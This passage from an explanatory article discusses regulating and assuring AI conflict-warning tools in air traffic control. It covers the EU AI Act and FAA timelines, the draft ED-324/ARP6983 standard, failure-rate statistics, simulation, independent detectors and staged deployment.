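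The European Union postponed the AI Act's main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Neither deadline applies to a provider's conflict-warning tool. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, but it sets no deadline for the Commission to adopt the aviation rules.

The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. Under the recitals, software intended solely for user assistance, efficiency or automation has no safety function, and the supplier determines the intended purpose. A conflict-warning tool clearly has a safety function, but a European equivalent of SMART, sold as a way to cut delays, might not. It might still meet the second part of the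 definition if it could send 12 extra flights into a sector beneath a storm. Suppliers and regulators are likely to disagree about such cases.

### The American roadmap and an unfinished standard

The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It sets out principles and plans, not requirements that an applicant could comply with. The agency wants to work within existing aviation requirements, gain experience with lower-risk uses first and rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. EASA's proposal makes the same distinction by excluding systems that learn online.

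The two agencies differ more in how they describe the human role. EASA has a growing set of objectives for human-AI teaming, including shared awareness of the situation. The FAA warns against treating AI as a person and describes it as a tool for which designers and users are responsible. The FAA's wording makes it harder to blame the software after an accident. EASA's approach gives developers more guidance, because calling a system a tool does not determine how its display should warn a controller that half its data are missing.

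The roadmap also has limited bearing on SMART, which the FAA itself bought and operates. A published safety case would have contained the benchmarks for expansion that the FAA's administrator did not give Congress.

Both agencies have been waiting for the same industry standard. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, an American standards body, has been working on it since 2019. The standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to describe how to develop aviation systems that contain machine learning and provide assurance for them. At an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*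 reports that the committee put its seventh draft out for open consultation.

In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December for both the standard and a report on human factors. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning were due in June 2027. EASA expects to draw partly on the committee's work to complete its accepted methods of compliance. Until those methods are complete, each applicant has to agree with its regulator on what evidence is enough, so two providers with the same tool could get different answers.

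EASA's Issue 02 partially applies its guidance to two air traffic examples, a model that predicts climb and descent rates and a system that spaces arrivals by time instead of distance. Either could be wrong in an unusual situation, such as when an aircraft has lost an engine, so both would be good examples for showing what evidence on abnormal operation should look like.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

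Testing could not prove a very low failure rate even if the standard were finished. If failures occur at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is *e* to the power of −*rn*, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, the upper limit on *r* at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/*n*.

To show that its tool fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, the provider would need 30 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. That would take about 3,400 years at one control position running continuously, or 34 years at 100 positions. A single dangerous failure during the test, even by chance, would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. Showing in this way that such failures are "extremely improbable", in the NPA's sense, would take 3 billion hours.

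The provider will also want to retrain the model, perhaps every year, as routes and aircraft change. The retrained model may behave differently in rare cases, so the hours collected with the old model are no longer direct evidence about the new one. The formula also assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the test. Britain's flight-planning software had run for years before one unusual flight plan stopped it.

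### Simulation

Simulation can accumulate operating hours quickly. Project Bluebird's digital twin runs a sector at about 50 times real speed, so 1,000 computers could simulate 30 million hours in 25 days. But the resulting failure rate would be for the simulator. A problem that occurs once every million hours in real traffic will not appear in 30 million simulated hours if nobody programmed it into the simulator.

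Simulating only the dangerous conditions is more efficient. Suppose that once every 10,000 hours, surveillance data degrade in a way that could mislead the tool. To keep dangerous failures below 1 in 10 million hours, the tool must then fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these cases. About 3,000 staged cases without a failure would show this, and a developer could run that many in a day.

The saving comes from the figure of 10,000 hours, which the provider has to defend separately. That figure can change quickly. If a new conflict zone makes interference with satellite navigation ten times as common, the dangerous failure rate rises tenfold even though the tool works as well as before. The 3,000 cases must also resemble the real ones. A developer who simulates sudden jumps in position, which are easy to program, learns little about how the tool handles slow drifts.

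Developers may also tune a model to a simulator without meaning to. Hidden exercises, as in Machine Basic Training, reduce this problem only until the developers have read the examiners' reports. Regulators could keep a larger bank of staged failures and draw a fresh sample for every new version of a model. Someone would have to pay for this bank and keep suppliers from seeing it.

### Independent checks

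Adding a second detector can reduce the reliability required of each. If the AI and a conventional detector each miss 1 conflict in 100, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1 in 10,000. The provider can test each with a few hundred conflicts instead of testing the pair with tens of thousands.

This is a good argument for keeping a simple safety net beside a complicated model, but it is weaker if both detectors can fail for the same reason. If the AI misses 1% of conflicts, and 5% of those misses come from false positions that mislead both detectors, the pair misses about 1 conflict in 1,700, nearly six times as many as the provider calculated. These shared failures occur in only 1 conflict in 2,000, so a test with a few hundred conflicts would probably never show them. The provider has to find shared causes by analysing the design, for example by tracing which sensors, clocks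 and networks supply each detector.

An independent assessor can examine the same chain with less incentive to approve it. EASA asks regulators to consider what they can review directly, what needs independent assessment, and what access to test evidence they require. Access is the weak point, because an assessor who repeats the supplier's tests on the supplier's data can find arithmetic errors but can't check how the system handles a storm that the recordings don't include.

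### Restricted use

Providers could also introduce the tool in stages, running it first in the background, where controllers cannot see it, then in a few sectors with normal traffic limits, and raising those limits only after it has performed well. Faults found early do less harm, and real traffic includes situations that no one thought to simulate.

Part of the objection is that restricted use produces too few hours to confirm a very low failure rate, although it can reveal a bad tool quickly. Five sectors using the tool for ten hours a day produce 18,250 hours a year. A year without a dangerous failure shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,100 hours, which is far from 1 in 10 million.

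Restricting a tool to fine weather and fully working radar can also give it an impressive record that contains no evidence about storms or outages. Running it in the background during storms would provide some of that evidence, since engineers could compare its warnings with what happened. But it would not show how controllers respond to the warnings, or what they overlook when the tool fails to give one.

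A provider should decide in advance which results will allow each step and which will send the tool back a step, because if it chooses the conditions after seeing the results, it can always find a reason to expand. For the conflict-warning tool, the conditions for raising a traffic limit might include a miss rate below 10% (the break-even point in the earlier example) with one radar missing, and a series of unannounced failures during which controllers kept a full sector safe.
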